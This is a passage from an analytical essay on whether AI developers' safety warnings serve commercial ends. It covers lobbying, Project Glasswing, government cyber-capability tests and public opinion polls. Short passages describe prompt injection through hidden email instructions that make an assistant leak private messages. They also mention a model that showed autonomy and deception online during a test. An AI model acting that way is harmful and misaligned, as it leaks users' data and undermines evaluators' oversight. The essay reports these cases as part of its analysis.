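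Such a reputation is hard to fake for long, because employees can see what the company does. OpenAI lost many of the people it had attracted this way. Daniel Kokotajlo told *Fortune* in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff who had worked on long-term risks of AI had left. Nolan cites about six people familiar with the safety team who said the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised. A company that hires people by talking about danger therefore has a commercial reason to do some real safety work, whatever its executives believe.

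Lovely doubts that companies still need such talk to attract engineers, since AI is now so prominent and lucrative. Lovely is probably right about most engineers. Safety researchers are a smaller group, and those who turn down higher pay for a cause will care more about what the company says and does.

Customers cannot tell in advance which AI model is secure, a problem Ross Anderson described for software, so they look for other signs. A bank can test a model on a few thousand cases, but it can't rule out that the model will leak a client's records next year. Choosing a supplier known for caution is sensible and easy to defend if something goes wrong. According to *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026), Anthropic's emphasis on safety has reassured corporate buyers that its models are less risky than competitors'.

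Buyers may infer too much from the warnings. A company can do excellent research on whether a future model might escape control and still sell a current model that invents figures in a spreadsheet. Some of that research does improve current products, however, because a model that reliably follows instructions is both safer and more useful.

Ordinary consumers may react differently. Gioino compares AI companies with airlines, which learned not to advertise safety because the word makes passengers think of crashes. By the 1930s airlines already avoided pictures of mountains, night flights, large bodies of water and maintenance work. Pan Am nonetheless ran a campaign about its security in the 1980s, and in 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. An aviation security expert told Gioino that this finally persuaded the industry to give up the word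 "safe".

Anthropic has advertised the dangers of its own technology, which airlines avoided doing. One of its television advertisements showed a burning house, a crowd being scanned by facial recognition and rows of tombstones, while a voice asked whether people could trust AI. Altman wrote that he had thought it was satire. Gioino thinks such images make the public afraid of every AI company, including Anthropic. Amodei disagrees and blames the public's distrust on the industry's failure so far to deliver the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases.

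Neither offers evidence about sales. The comparison with airlines is also imperfect, because a nervous passenger fears dying on the flight he is about to book, while someone who fears superintelligence does not expect to die from using a chatbot today. But if Gioino is right, warnings attract businesses and put off consumers, so they would suit Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from businesses, much better than OpenAI, which has far more consumers to lose.

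### How a safety law could hurt competitors

David Sacks, President Trump's former top AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to obtain rules that would sideline its competitors, a form of regulatory capture. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has made similar arguments.

A law can help a company that has to obey it if it hurts competitors more. Suppose every developer must spend $20 million a year on tests and reports. A company with revenue of $20 billion would pay 0.1% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would pay half. The large company loses $20 million but may gain customers when the start-up closes, and other founders may never start a rival company.

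Lawmakers can block this route by exempting small companies. The revenue threshold in California's transparency act would spare this start-up most of the duties. A law with such a threshold can still favour one large company over another. If one developer already lets outside evaluators into its offices, as Anthropic has promised to do, a law that forces every developer to admit them would require little change from that company and more from its competitors. Rules can also be hardest to meet for companies that publish their models' weights, the trained parameters, because anyone can then download and run the model, and the company cannot withdraw it or monitor its use. Meta was the best known of these companies when LeCun worked there, so he also had a stake in the argument.

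An email from Altman shows that he did think about how to hold back new competitors. In October 2022 he told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 for people to run on their own computers. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email became public through Musk's lawsuit, and Willison (2026) reproduces it. But Altman was proposing to give a model away, which is almost the opposite of frightening governments into restricting models. The email is good evidence that he had the motive Sacks suspects, but it doesn't show that he pursued it through regulation.

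Someone who sincerely believes the race argument would also ask for regulation, so a company's motives are easier to judge from what it does when legislators draft a law that would restrict it.

### What the companies asked lawmakers for

OpenAI's record on the EU's AI Act contrasts most sharply with its words. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most capable models. The same month he said that OpenAI might leave Europe if the EU's rules became too burdensome. Calo found the threat "telling", though Altman soon withdrew it. TIME then reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 against treating general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as "high-risk", the category with the heaviest duties. One can reasonably defend OpenAI's position, because the EU meant the category for particular uses, such as hiring or medical devices, but OpenAI was still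 seeking lighter rules for its own product shortly before Altman asked the US government for stricter ones.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was a more direct test because it addressed catastrophic risk and applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and it would have let the state sue them over severe harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill, got many of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered xAI.

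Musk and, after the amendments, Anthropic were therefore willing to accept a law that would bind them, but the opponents were not. Lovely concludes that most of the industry does not want regulation, whatever it says in public. His conclusion fits their conduct and is hard to reconcile with Sacks's theory that companies use fear to get safety laws passed, since three of the largest tried to stop this one. They may have wanted a different law that did more harm to smaller competitors.

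The state's next attempt, SB 53, became the transparency act of 2025. Anthropic endorsed it before the legislature passed it. OpenAI asked the governor to treat developers as compliant if they had signed up to comparable federal or European arrangements, which would have spared it a separate set of state duties. Anthropic sought a rule that would bind itself, but one that would require little new work, since it was already publishing the kinds of documents the act mainly requires.

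Election spending also divided the companies. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped to fund a much better-funded group, Leading the Future, which wants a single national framework instead of a patchwork of state laws. He gave the money personally, so it does not establish OpenAI's position, but it fits poorly with the statement he and Altman published that November about limiting how capable AI becomes. Anthropic's money supported rules that would apply to Anthropic, though a group that depends on one developer's donations may also let that developer influence the details.

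By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both asking for national regulation and independent testing before release. When the Associated Press questioned them, Anthropic said it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training. Anthropic's answer is fair, given its record in California. But President Trump had rejected the need for new rules, and a company risks little by requesting a law it doesn't expect to pass.

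The details of Anthropic's proposals are therefore more useful than the request. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. According to The Next Web, safety campaigners found it weaker than the main bill already under discussion. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. The bill would have placed light requirements on Anthropic and might have freed the company from stricter rules in some states.

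Amodei proposed much more in November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, according to Axios. That description partly fits the evaluators, since Anthropic had already agreed to admit them. It does not fit the waiting period well, because the wait would hold back whichever company had the strongest model most, and Anthropic was one of the leaders.

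The October draft and the November essay are hard to reconcile. Amodei may have toughened his position after the criticism, or Anthropic may have drafted the bill around what it thought Congress would accept. A company that wanted credit for strict proposals while lobbying for mild ones would also behave like this. If legislators take up the stricter version, Anthropic's support for it would be the best evidence against that last explanation.

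### Mixed motives

In *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, the writer Cal Newport argues that the companies' position is indefensible whether or not executives believe their own warnings. If they do, he says, they must stop work immediately and lobby to make others stop. If they carry on, he concludes that they don't really believe them. This leaves out people who believe the warnings but keep building because they accept the race argument, rightly or wrongly.

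Calo gives a more realistic description of the people who signed the 2023 statement. He knew many of them and thought most were genuinely concerned, but still believed that market forces had helped produce the statement. An employee at a leading developer, who had discussed the issue privately with the founders, similarly told Lovely that their concern was "usually" quite genuine.

Sincere warnings can bring in money even if nobody plans it. Of ten founders who all fear AI, some might never start a company, some might start one and keep quiet, and a few might start one and speak openly about the danger. If openness attracts anxious researchers and cautious customers, the outspoken founders' companies will grow faster, and the public will hear mainly from them. Warnings and commercial success will then go together, even though no founder warned in order to succeed. Once the founders notice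 the connection, they also have a commercial reason to keep warning.

None of this shows whether the danger is real. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe, and then a company warns of one. If the company would be twice as likely to issue the warning when the danger is real as when it isn't, the listener should raise the estimate to about 18%. If the company would profit from the warning in either case and would be equally likely to issue it, the warning is no evidence in either direction, and the estimate should stay at 10%.

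Reassurances about AI deserve the same skepticism as warnings when the speaker has a financial interest. Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers need, and Meta has invested billions of dollars in AI, so both gain when people stop worrying. Someone who ignores Amodei because he owns shares in Anthropic should ignore Nvidia's Jensen Huang for the same reason, and rely instead on tests that outsiders can repeat and on researchers with no stake in whether AI is dangerous.

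## What changes when the developer also sells the defence?

Microsoft began charging for antivirus protection in 2006, and critics objected that it would earn money from weaknesses in its own operating system. AI developers have a related conflict of interest, but the danger comes from something their product does well. A model that is good at programming can find flaws in other companies' software and turn them into attacks. Its developer learns of this ability first, because it tests the model before releasing it. The developer can then sell the same model to the people who have to repair the flaws.

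| | PC viruses, 1992 | Windows, 2006 | AI models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | Virus writers | Attackers exploiting flaws in Windows | A model's ability to attack other companies' software |
| Who could know of it first | Researchers and antivirus companies | Microsoft, researchers or attackers | The developer |
| Who sold protection | Antivirus companies | Microsoft and antivirus companies | The developer, and security vendors using its models |

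When one company sold the software and another sold the defence, customers could compare two accounts. If an antivirus company exaggerated a weakness in Windows, Microsoft had a reason to contradict it. But when an AI developer describes a model that only its own staff have used, nobody outside the company knows enough to contradict it.

Each improvement in a model's programming ability also makes attacks easier, which adds to the demand for the defence the developer sells. This isn't a protection racket, because the developer did not put the flaws into other people's software, and keeping its model private would not remove them.

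### Anthropic holds back Claude Mythos Preview

News of Claude Mythos Preview first came out about two weeks before its launch, when human error and a misconfigured publishing system exposed a draft blog post about the model, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Anthropic formally announced the model on 7 April 2026 in *Project Glasswing*, saying that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The model's ability came from general progress in programming and reasoning, which every competitor was also pursuing, rather than from special training for this work.

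Anthropic therefore kept the model from general release and gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing. Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Apple, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. More than 40 others that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value because it sets the model's price.

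Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is roughly a word). They could also buy access through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so those three partners stood to earn money from the remedy as well. Security vendors such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks used to warn customers about other firms' products, but here they were using the product of the firm that had given the warning.

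The programme grew quickly. On 2 June, Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and it invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to join. By then it had also released Claude Security, a product that uses Anthropic's public models to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs. By October, security professionals who passed Anthropic's checks could apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models.

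Anthropic gave up some revenue by withholding its best model from most customers, but it also gained publicity, a new line of business and close relations with some of the world's largest technology companies. These gains make the decision weaker evidence of sincerity than the size of the market it gave up suggests, though a company that cared only about sales could have released the model to everyone.

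### OpenAI's parallel programme

A week later OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests about hacking. OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it would start with vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams could have the usual limits relaxed to a lesser degree after proving their identity. OpenAI named the first participating organisations two days later in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). On 7 May it began a limited preview of a successor, which it described in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

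The two companies restricted different things, though news reports tended to treat their announcements as the same. Anthropic withheld a whole model because it did not trust its safeguards to stop misuse. OpenAI considered its safeguards good enough for broad use of its current models and withheld only a version with weaker safeguards. It also wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". This reads like a criticism of Glasswing's short list of partners, though OpenAI still decides what proves that someone is a defender.

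OpenAI also had a defence to sell. It said Codex Security, its scanning product, had helped fix more than 3,000 serious flaws.

### Was the launch publicity?

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier criticised Microsoft in 2001 for playing down its flaws. In April 2026 he complained about Anthropic, which was drawing attention to danger. In *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, he called the launch "very much a PR play" and said it had worked, because reporters were repeating Anthropic's points uncritically. But a company can advertise a real danger, and in the same post Schneier wrote that everyone who was panicking was right about the problem, even if nobody could predict the timing.

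Schneier doubted that Mythos Preview was unique, on the grounds that the security company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's findings with older, cheaper, public models. Aisle's own claim, in Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, is only that small models recovered "much of the same analysis" of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Aisle told the models which code to examine and what kind of flaw to look for, and gave them hints. That is much easier than searching millions of lines without knowing whether they contain a flaw. The experiment shows that cheap models can recognise a serious flaw when an expert directs them to it, but not that they would have found it themselves.

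Aisle had its own interest in the result. Fort concludes that the commercial advantage comes from the system that experts build around a model, and Aisle sells such a system.

Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, is now the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist. In the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she objected that Anthropic had not compared the model with existing automated tools or said how often it raised false alarms. She added that restricting the model stopped experts from checking the claims, while Anthropic could present the restriction as a public service. Critics had made a similar complaint when OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019.

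False alarms matter because skilled people have to check each report. If a model produces 1,000 reports and 900 are wrong, they must check all 1,000 to find the 100 real flaws. Anthropic later published figures that partly address Khlaaf's point, and the security writer Davi Ottenheimer broke them down. The model had produced 23,019 findings and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People had checked 1,752, and 90.6% of those were real, or about 1,590 confirmed flaws.

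That rate is impressive, but it may not hold for the other 4,450 serious findings if reviewers began with the most convincing reports. Khlaaf also asked how many of the flaws an ordinary scanning tool would have caught, and the figures don't show that.

### What the British government's tests found

The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that had been giving similar tests to AI models since 2023, got early access to Mythos Preview. It published its April results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. No model had solved any puzzle at that level before April 2025.

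Real attacks require many steps in sequence, so the institute also built a simulated company network that a model could take over in 32 steps. The institute estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while Anthropic's next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The writer Cal Newport had suggested that Mythos Preview might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, he wanted people to discount AI companies' claims almost entirely. That was reasonable while nobody but its developer had tested the model, but the institute's results contradict his guess about its ability.

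Mythos Preview's abilities may not have been unusual. The institute soon found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 roughly level with it and concluded that such abilities were a by-product of broader progress, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI had put GPT-5.5 on sale in late April, with safeguards, within about three weeks of Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview from the public as too dangerous.

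In December the institute reported on Zero Energy, a much harder simulated network. The institute and the security firm SpecterOps had spent five months building it, without deliberately leaving a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the details.

| | Claude Mythos Preview, reported in April | GPT-6.2 Astra, reported in December |
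|---|---|---|
| Network | Small and weakly defended, with a planted route | Hardened, with no planted route |
| Successful attempts | 3 of 10 | 12 of 12 |
| Active defenders | None | None |
| Typical cost of success | Not given | $168 and 15.4 hours |

The slightly older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in all 11 attempts that it finished. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never succeeded. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he and his colleagues had expected the test to go unsolved for much longer.

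Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the reasons for caution. The testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. None of this explains why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the comparison between the models is more reliable than any forecast about a particular company's network.

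OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking ability, and the institute said its results supported this. OpenAI defines the rating partly by whether a model, given only a general goal, can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. The security firm Irregular found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against "fully hardened" ones. The two testers evidently mean different things by "hardened". Under either meaning, OpenAI's warning about this model was not empty marketing.

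### Who gets protected, and who pays

Spending more on a model produces more discoveries. In the April tests, Mythos Preview kept making progress up to the institute's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. The writer Drew Breunig, cited in Willison (2026), infers from this that a system's owner must spend more tokens looking for flaws than attackers will spend exploiting them. If Breunig is right, a customer who fears that another will use a model to attack has to buy more tokens for defence, and the developer sells tokens to both.

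The rule is probably too simple. Once somebody repairs a flaw in a widely used program, every user can benefit without repeating the search. An attacker also has to turn a flaw into a working attack, and Schneier thought in April that this step gave defenders an advantage for the moment. By July the security engineer Eric Rescorla judged, in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), that the situation favoured attackers and might do so for some time.

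The hardest work may come after a flaw is found. Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and repairing flaws. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* points out that organisations have long taken weeks or months to install a repair after its release, while an AI-assisted attacker might need only minutes or hours. Schools, hospitals and utilities often can't afford modern defences or replace old systems for which no repair exists. They may move to services run by the few large companies that had early access to the strongest models.

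In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and David Lie saw a further gap in Glasswing. Models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as popular browsers and open-source projects. They are likely to miss more flaws in medical devices, industrial controls and regional banks' systems, but an attacker who knows one of those fields could supply the missing expertise, so Schneier and Lie wanted outside specialists to have access. Anthropic's June expansion partly met this objection by adding power, water and healthcare organisations.

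Restricting a model can only delay the spread of its abilities, and perhaps not for long. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that Glasswing was "really necessary" because freely downloadable models might match the leading models at finding flaws in about six months. The AI Security Institute found that freely downloadable models trailed the leaders by six to ten months in 2025 and that the gap had since narrowed, though it could not say whether they would match the latest jumps. Just Security reported that at least one group also gained access to Mythos Preview without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors.

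Platformer's writer, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, described Glasswing as the company's founding idea put into practice, because a cautious developer had reached a dangerous ability first and used it for defence. He also called the premise deeply uncomfortable, because protection from dangerous models depended on somebody building one. Anthropic now held details of unrepaired flaws in other people's software, which made it more powerful and a more attractive target for thieves.

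### Misuse reports and the developers' own flaws

Developers also publish reports about criminals and governments that misuse their models. In 2025, for example, Anthropic reported on hackers it linked to the Chinese state. Just Security notes that the hackers used fairly unsophisticated tools and got into only a handful of their targets.

The research firm Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* defends such reports against security professionals who had dismissed them as hype, though it accepts that they are marketing. Companies hesitate to buy AI they don't trust, and a developer can use a report to assure them that it noticed the abuse, stopped it and added protections. Forrester still considers the reports useful because only the developer can see what people type into its model.

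The reports themselves support Forrester. They mostly describe attackers using AI to speed up old methods such as fraudulent emails. Someone who wanted only to spread FUD would have written something more frightening, such as a story about an entirely new kind of attack.

But developers can report only the abuse they detect. Suppose one company catches 30 out of 40 hostile groups and another catches 30 out of 3,000. They could publish identical reports, and readers could not tell which company had the better defences. Forrester has a commercial interest too, since it sells advice to security managers. It recommends the reports to them as "ammo" for winning larger budgets.

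A developer that is frank about other people's misuse may be less frank about flaws in its own product. It could dismiss an outside researcher's discovery as intended behaviour, much as Schneier said Microsoft once dismissed reports as theoretical. Forrester is more favourable, saying that AI companies know about their security problems, disclose some of them and are actively trying to fix them, unlike security vendors that admit a flaw only when a government forces them to. But Forrester does not say how many outside reports the developers accept or reject, so this doesn't rule out such dismissals.

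In AI, too, it is hard to distinguish a flaw from a design choice. People want an assistant to read their email and act on it, but an attacker can send an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant may follow them and leak private messages. Rescorla writes that nobody knows how to secure such systems completely. A developer may be right to call this behaviour a consequence of the design, but the customer's messages are still leaked.

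### The cryptography statement

On 5 December 2026 both companies issued a joint warning that outsiders could hardly check (Anthropic 2026). While testing unreleased models in the preceding months, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, including payments, passwords and messages. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

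The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public but urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods are meant to withstand quantum computers and do not share these weaknesses. Each company had planned to finish its own move several years from now but brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) took the statement as a strong sign that no sudden collapse was coming.

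On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, said there was no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both could be accurate if the danger is serious but slow to arrive.

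Neither company would name the affected algorithms. Bitcoin depends on one common type of cryptography, and its owners could not tell from the statement whether that type was safe. The price rose by about 3% and fell back the same day.

Secrecy makes sense here because a detailed account could help attackers before anyone replaces the vulnerable systems. But it also means the public has to trust two companies and a government that learned of the weaknesses from those companies. In 1992, John McAfee had an equally good reason to refuse a reporter a sample of the Michelangelo virus, but his figures on the virus were badly wrong.

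The commercial motive looks weaker here than it did for Glasswing. The post-quantum methods are public standards from NIST, a US government agency, so a bank does not have to buy them from Anthropic or OpenAI. Replacing their own systems early will cost both companies money. Outsiders can check part of that work, because anyone who connects to a website can see which encryption it offers. The companies did use the statement to defend their research, arguing that early discovery gives defenders time and that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses.

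### What outside testing can and cannot repair

The worst problem with a developer's warning is that nobody else has seen the evidence, and independent tests fix that. The 1992 comparison that ranked John McAfee's program first was not independent, because McAfee paid for it. The AI Security Institute, a public body that sells neither models nor protection, can compare a new model with older ones from several companies. If it had found that Mythos Preview performed no better than Opus 4.6, the results would have embarrassed Anthropic.

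*That Mythos moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, says the institute's job was to measure the model's abilities, not to judge Anthropic's motives for restricting it.

Testers also depend on the developer for access. Anthropic later offered the public Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards. Several independent organisations could not evaluate it fully because it refused some test questions or passed them to a weaker model, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The institute avoided this problem in November by testing GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, but such a test measures a model's capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get it to do.

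That depends on the safeguards, and much of the evidence about them comes from the developers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each new trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI may block the account before the tenth, so the true figure could be much lower. An outsider would need to test the finished product to find out.

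Testing can itself cause harm. In one AI Security Institute evaluation, a model showed risks of autonomy and deception on the real internet, unprompted and more clearly than the institute had seen before. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the developer's filters. It notified GitHub, the software platform the model had accessed.

Late publication also limits how useful the results are. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released the model within about a week. The institute published its independent findings on 1 December, so customers had the product for roughly two weeks before they could read them. Schneier and Lie proposed mandatory publication of overall performance figures, such as false-alarm rates, along with independent audits and funded access for academic researchers.

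Those measures would give the public better information, but somebody would still have to choose which organisations get a restricted model first. In the spring of 2026 that choice was mainly Anthropic's. European governments asked why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security. The US government reportedly opposed a plan to admit another 70 organisations, and in June, after weeks of discussion with officials, Anthropic invited about 150.

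## Do the mixed messages confuse the public and lawmakers?

People who call AI developers' messages confusing may mean any of three things. Listeners may doubt that the danger is real. They may accept that it is real but doubt the company's motive for talking about it. Or they may agree on both points but disagree about which risk governments should tackle first.

A developer that warns about a product while selling it can easily make people doubt the danger or the developer's motives. It has less influence over which risks people consider most important. A truck driver who fears for his job and a parent worried about chatbots would rank the risks differently even if every AI executive had been consistent.

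### Why a warning persuades less when it may pay

A calculation with illustrative figures shows how much suspicion about motive can weaken a warning. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a new technology is seriously dangerous. In an industry where admitting a danger harms the maker, suppose makers admit one 20% of the time when it exists and 1% of the time when it doesn't. Out of 1,000 such technologies, 300 would be dangerous, and their makers would admit it in 60 cases. Makers of the 700 safe ones would raise 7 false alarms. So 60 of the 67 admissions would be true, and a listener who hears one should raise the estimate to about 90%.

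Now suppose that warnings can attract investors, recruits and customers, so makers warn 90% of the time when the danger exists and 60% of the time when it doesn't. That gives 270 true warnings and 420 false ones, so a listener who hears a warning should raise the estimated chance of danger only to 39%.

| | Admissions are costly | Warnings may pay |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a warning if the danger is real | 20% | 90% |
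| Chance of a warning if it is not | 1% | 60% |
| Listener's belief after a warning | 90% | 39% |
| Listener's belief after silence | 26% | 10% |

The difference comes from the ratio between the first two rows. In the left-hand column, a warning is 20 times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, but in the right-hand column it is only 1.5 times as likely. The makers in the right-hand column need not be lying, since some of the 420 false warnings could come from founders who sincerely overestimate the danger and whose companies grew because they spoke about it. Listeners can't tell these founders from cynical ones, so they discount both groups' warnings equally.

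Unlike a warning, a company's silence about danger is more informative when most other companies in its industry warn. Silence should then be reassuring, unless the company has its own reasons for saying little, as Meta may have had. When companies rarely admit danger, listeners learn almost nothing from one company's silence.

The calculation also shows how one message can divide an audience. Two people who both start at 30% hear the same executive's warning. One thinks it will cost the company money and moves to 90%, while the other thinks it is advertising and moves to 39%. They now disagree sharply about the technology only because they believe different things about the company.

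Even the suspicious listener's estimate of the danger ends above 30%. A warning should lower that estimate only if companies warn more often when there is no danger than when there is. Someone who distrusts the companies may therefore have good reason to ignore their warnings, but has little reason to conclude that AI is safe.

A listener in this position can look for speakers who have no financial stake in the technology. Suppose a university scientist would warn 40% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. If that scientist also gave a warning, the listener's estimate that the danger is real would rise from 39% to about 72%, provided the scientist had not just relied on the company.

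### Americans fear the danger and distrust the companies

Many Americans seem to share the executives' fears without trusting the executives. In a national poll released on 30 September 2026, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). At least 47% of adults must therefore hold both views.

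People can therefore worry about the dangers Sam Altman and Dario Amodei describe without trusting either man. They have heard similar warnings from scientists, and by September they had read about AI agents breaking into other companies' servers. Films have also added to the worry. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that people relate to *Terminator*, in which "the robots came back and killed everybody", but his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

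Opinion about the companies' motives is more mixed than the low trust suggests. In May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults what they thought AI companies were encouraging people to use AI for. Of those surveyed, 78% said the companies wanted to give themselves more power, and the same share said they wanted to replace human workers. But 71% said the companies wanted scientific and medical advances, and 68% said they wanted to make people's tasks easier. At least 49% must therefore have believed that the companies wanted both power and scientific progress.

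This view is reasonable because the founders' own emails and journals show that they wanted money, influence and scientific progress at the same time. Fairly similar shares of Democrats (83%) and Republicans (75%) named power. But the published answers are all yes or no, so they don't show how many people were unsure.

In an earlier poll, from April 2025, Quinnipiac University (2025) asked whether the people and organisations leading AI development represented the respondent's interests. More than half (54%) said they didn't know enough to answer, while 37% said no and only 5% said yes. That is the clearest evidence of confusion about the companies in any of these polls. By September 2026 almost everyone had an opinion about whether to trust the companies' leaders, but that was an easier question, because someone can distrust a chief executive without knowing what he wants.

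Polls about extinction give very different results, partly because they ask about different things.

| Poll | What people said | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | They were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| YouGov, 2026 | They were concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
| The Argument, May and June 2026 | Human extinction because of AI was likely | 27% |
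| The Argument, same poll | AI was one of their two most important issues | 6% |

Someone can be concerned about an event and still think it unlikely, as most people who buy fire insurance do, so the 73% and 27% figures are consistent. The gap between the last two rows is stranger. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that a quarter of the 3,008 registered voters polled thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI among their top issues. That leaves only about 2% who thought extinction was likely and did rank AI among their top issues.

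The title of that article is unfair to these voters. People tend to name issues on which a vote could change something, and few think either party would handle AI well. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's polling institute. On AI, 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans, but 39% trusted neither. Some of the 27% may also have given an answer they hadn't thought about much. The Argument's poll took place before the companies disclosed the break-ins, so AI may rank higher now.

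People were much clearer about what they wanted governments to do. In the AP-NORC poll (margin of error 2.9 percentage points), 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow development, not stop it. Amodei and Altman were asking for something close to this that month, so distrust of them did not prevent broad agreement with their proposal.

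Some people in the industry blame the warnings for making the public hostile to AI. According to *Why people don't trust AI and what to do about it*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, leading companies have compared AI to nuclear weapons to make their technology seem extraordinarily powerful. As a result, the letter says, a significant part of the public now thinks AI could end the world. DeepLearning.AI sells online courses on AI, so it has a reason to want a calmer public. Its complaint is nearly the opposite of the worry that mixed messages confuse people, because it assumes that people heard the warnings and believed them.

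The polls give this theory limited support. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. The break-ins and the executives' loudest warnings came between those two polls. These events may have increased fear of a catastrophe, but they seem to have barely changed how people expect AI to affect their everyday lives.

### What happens when people read about extinction

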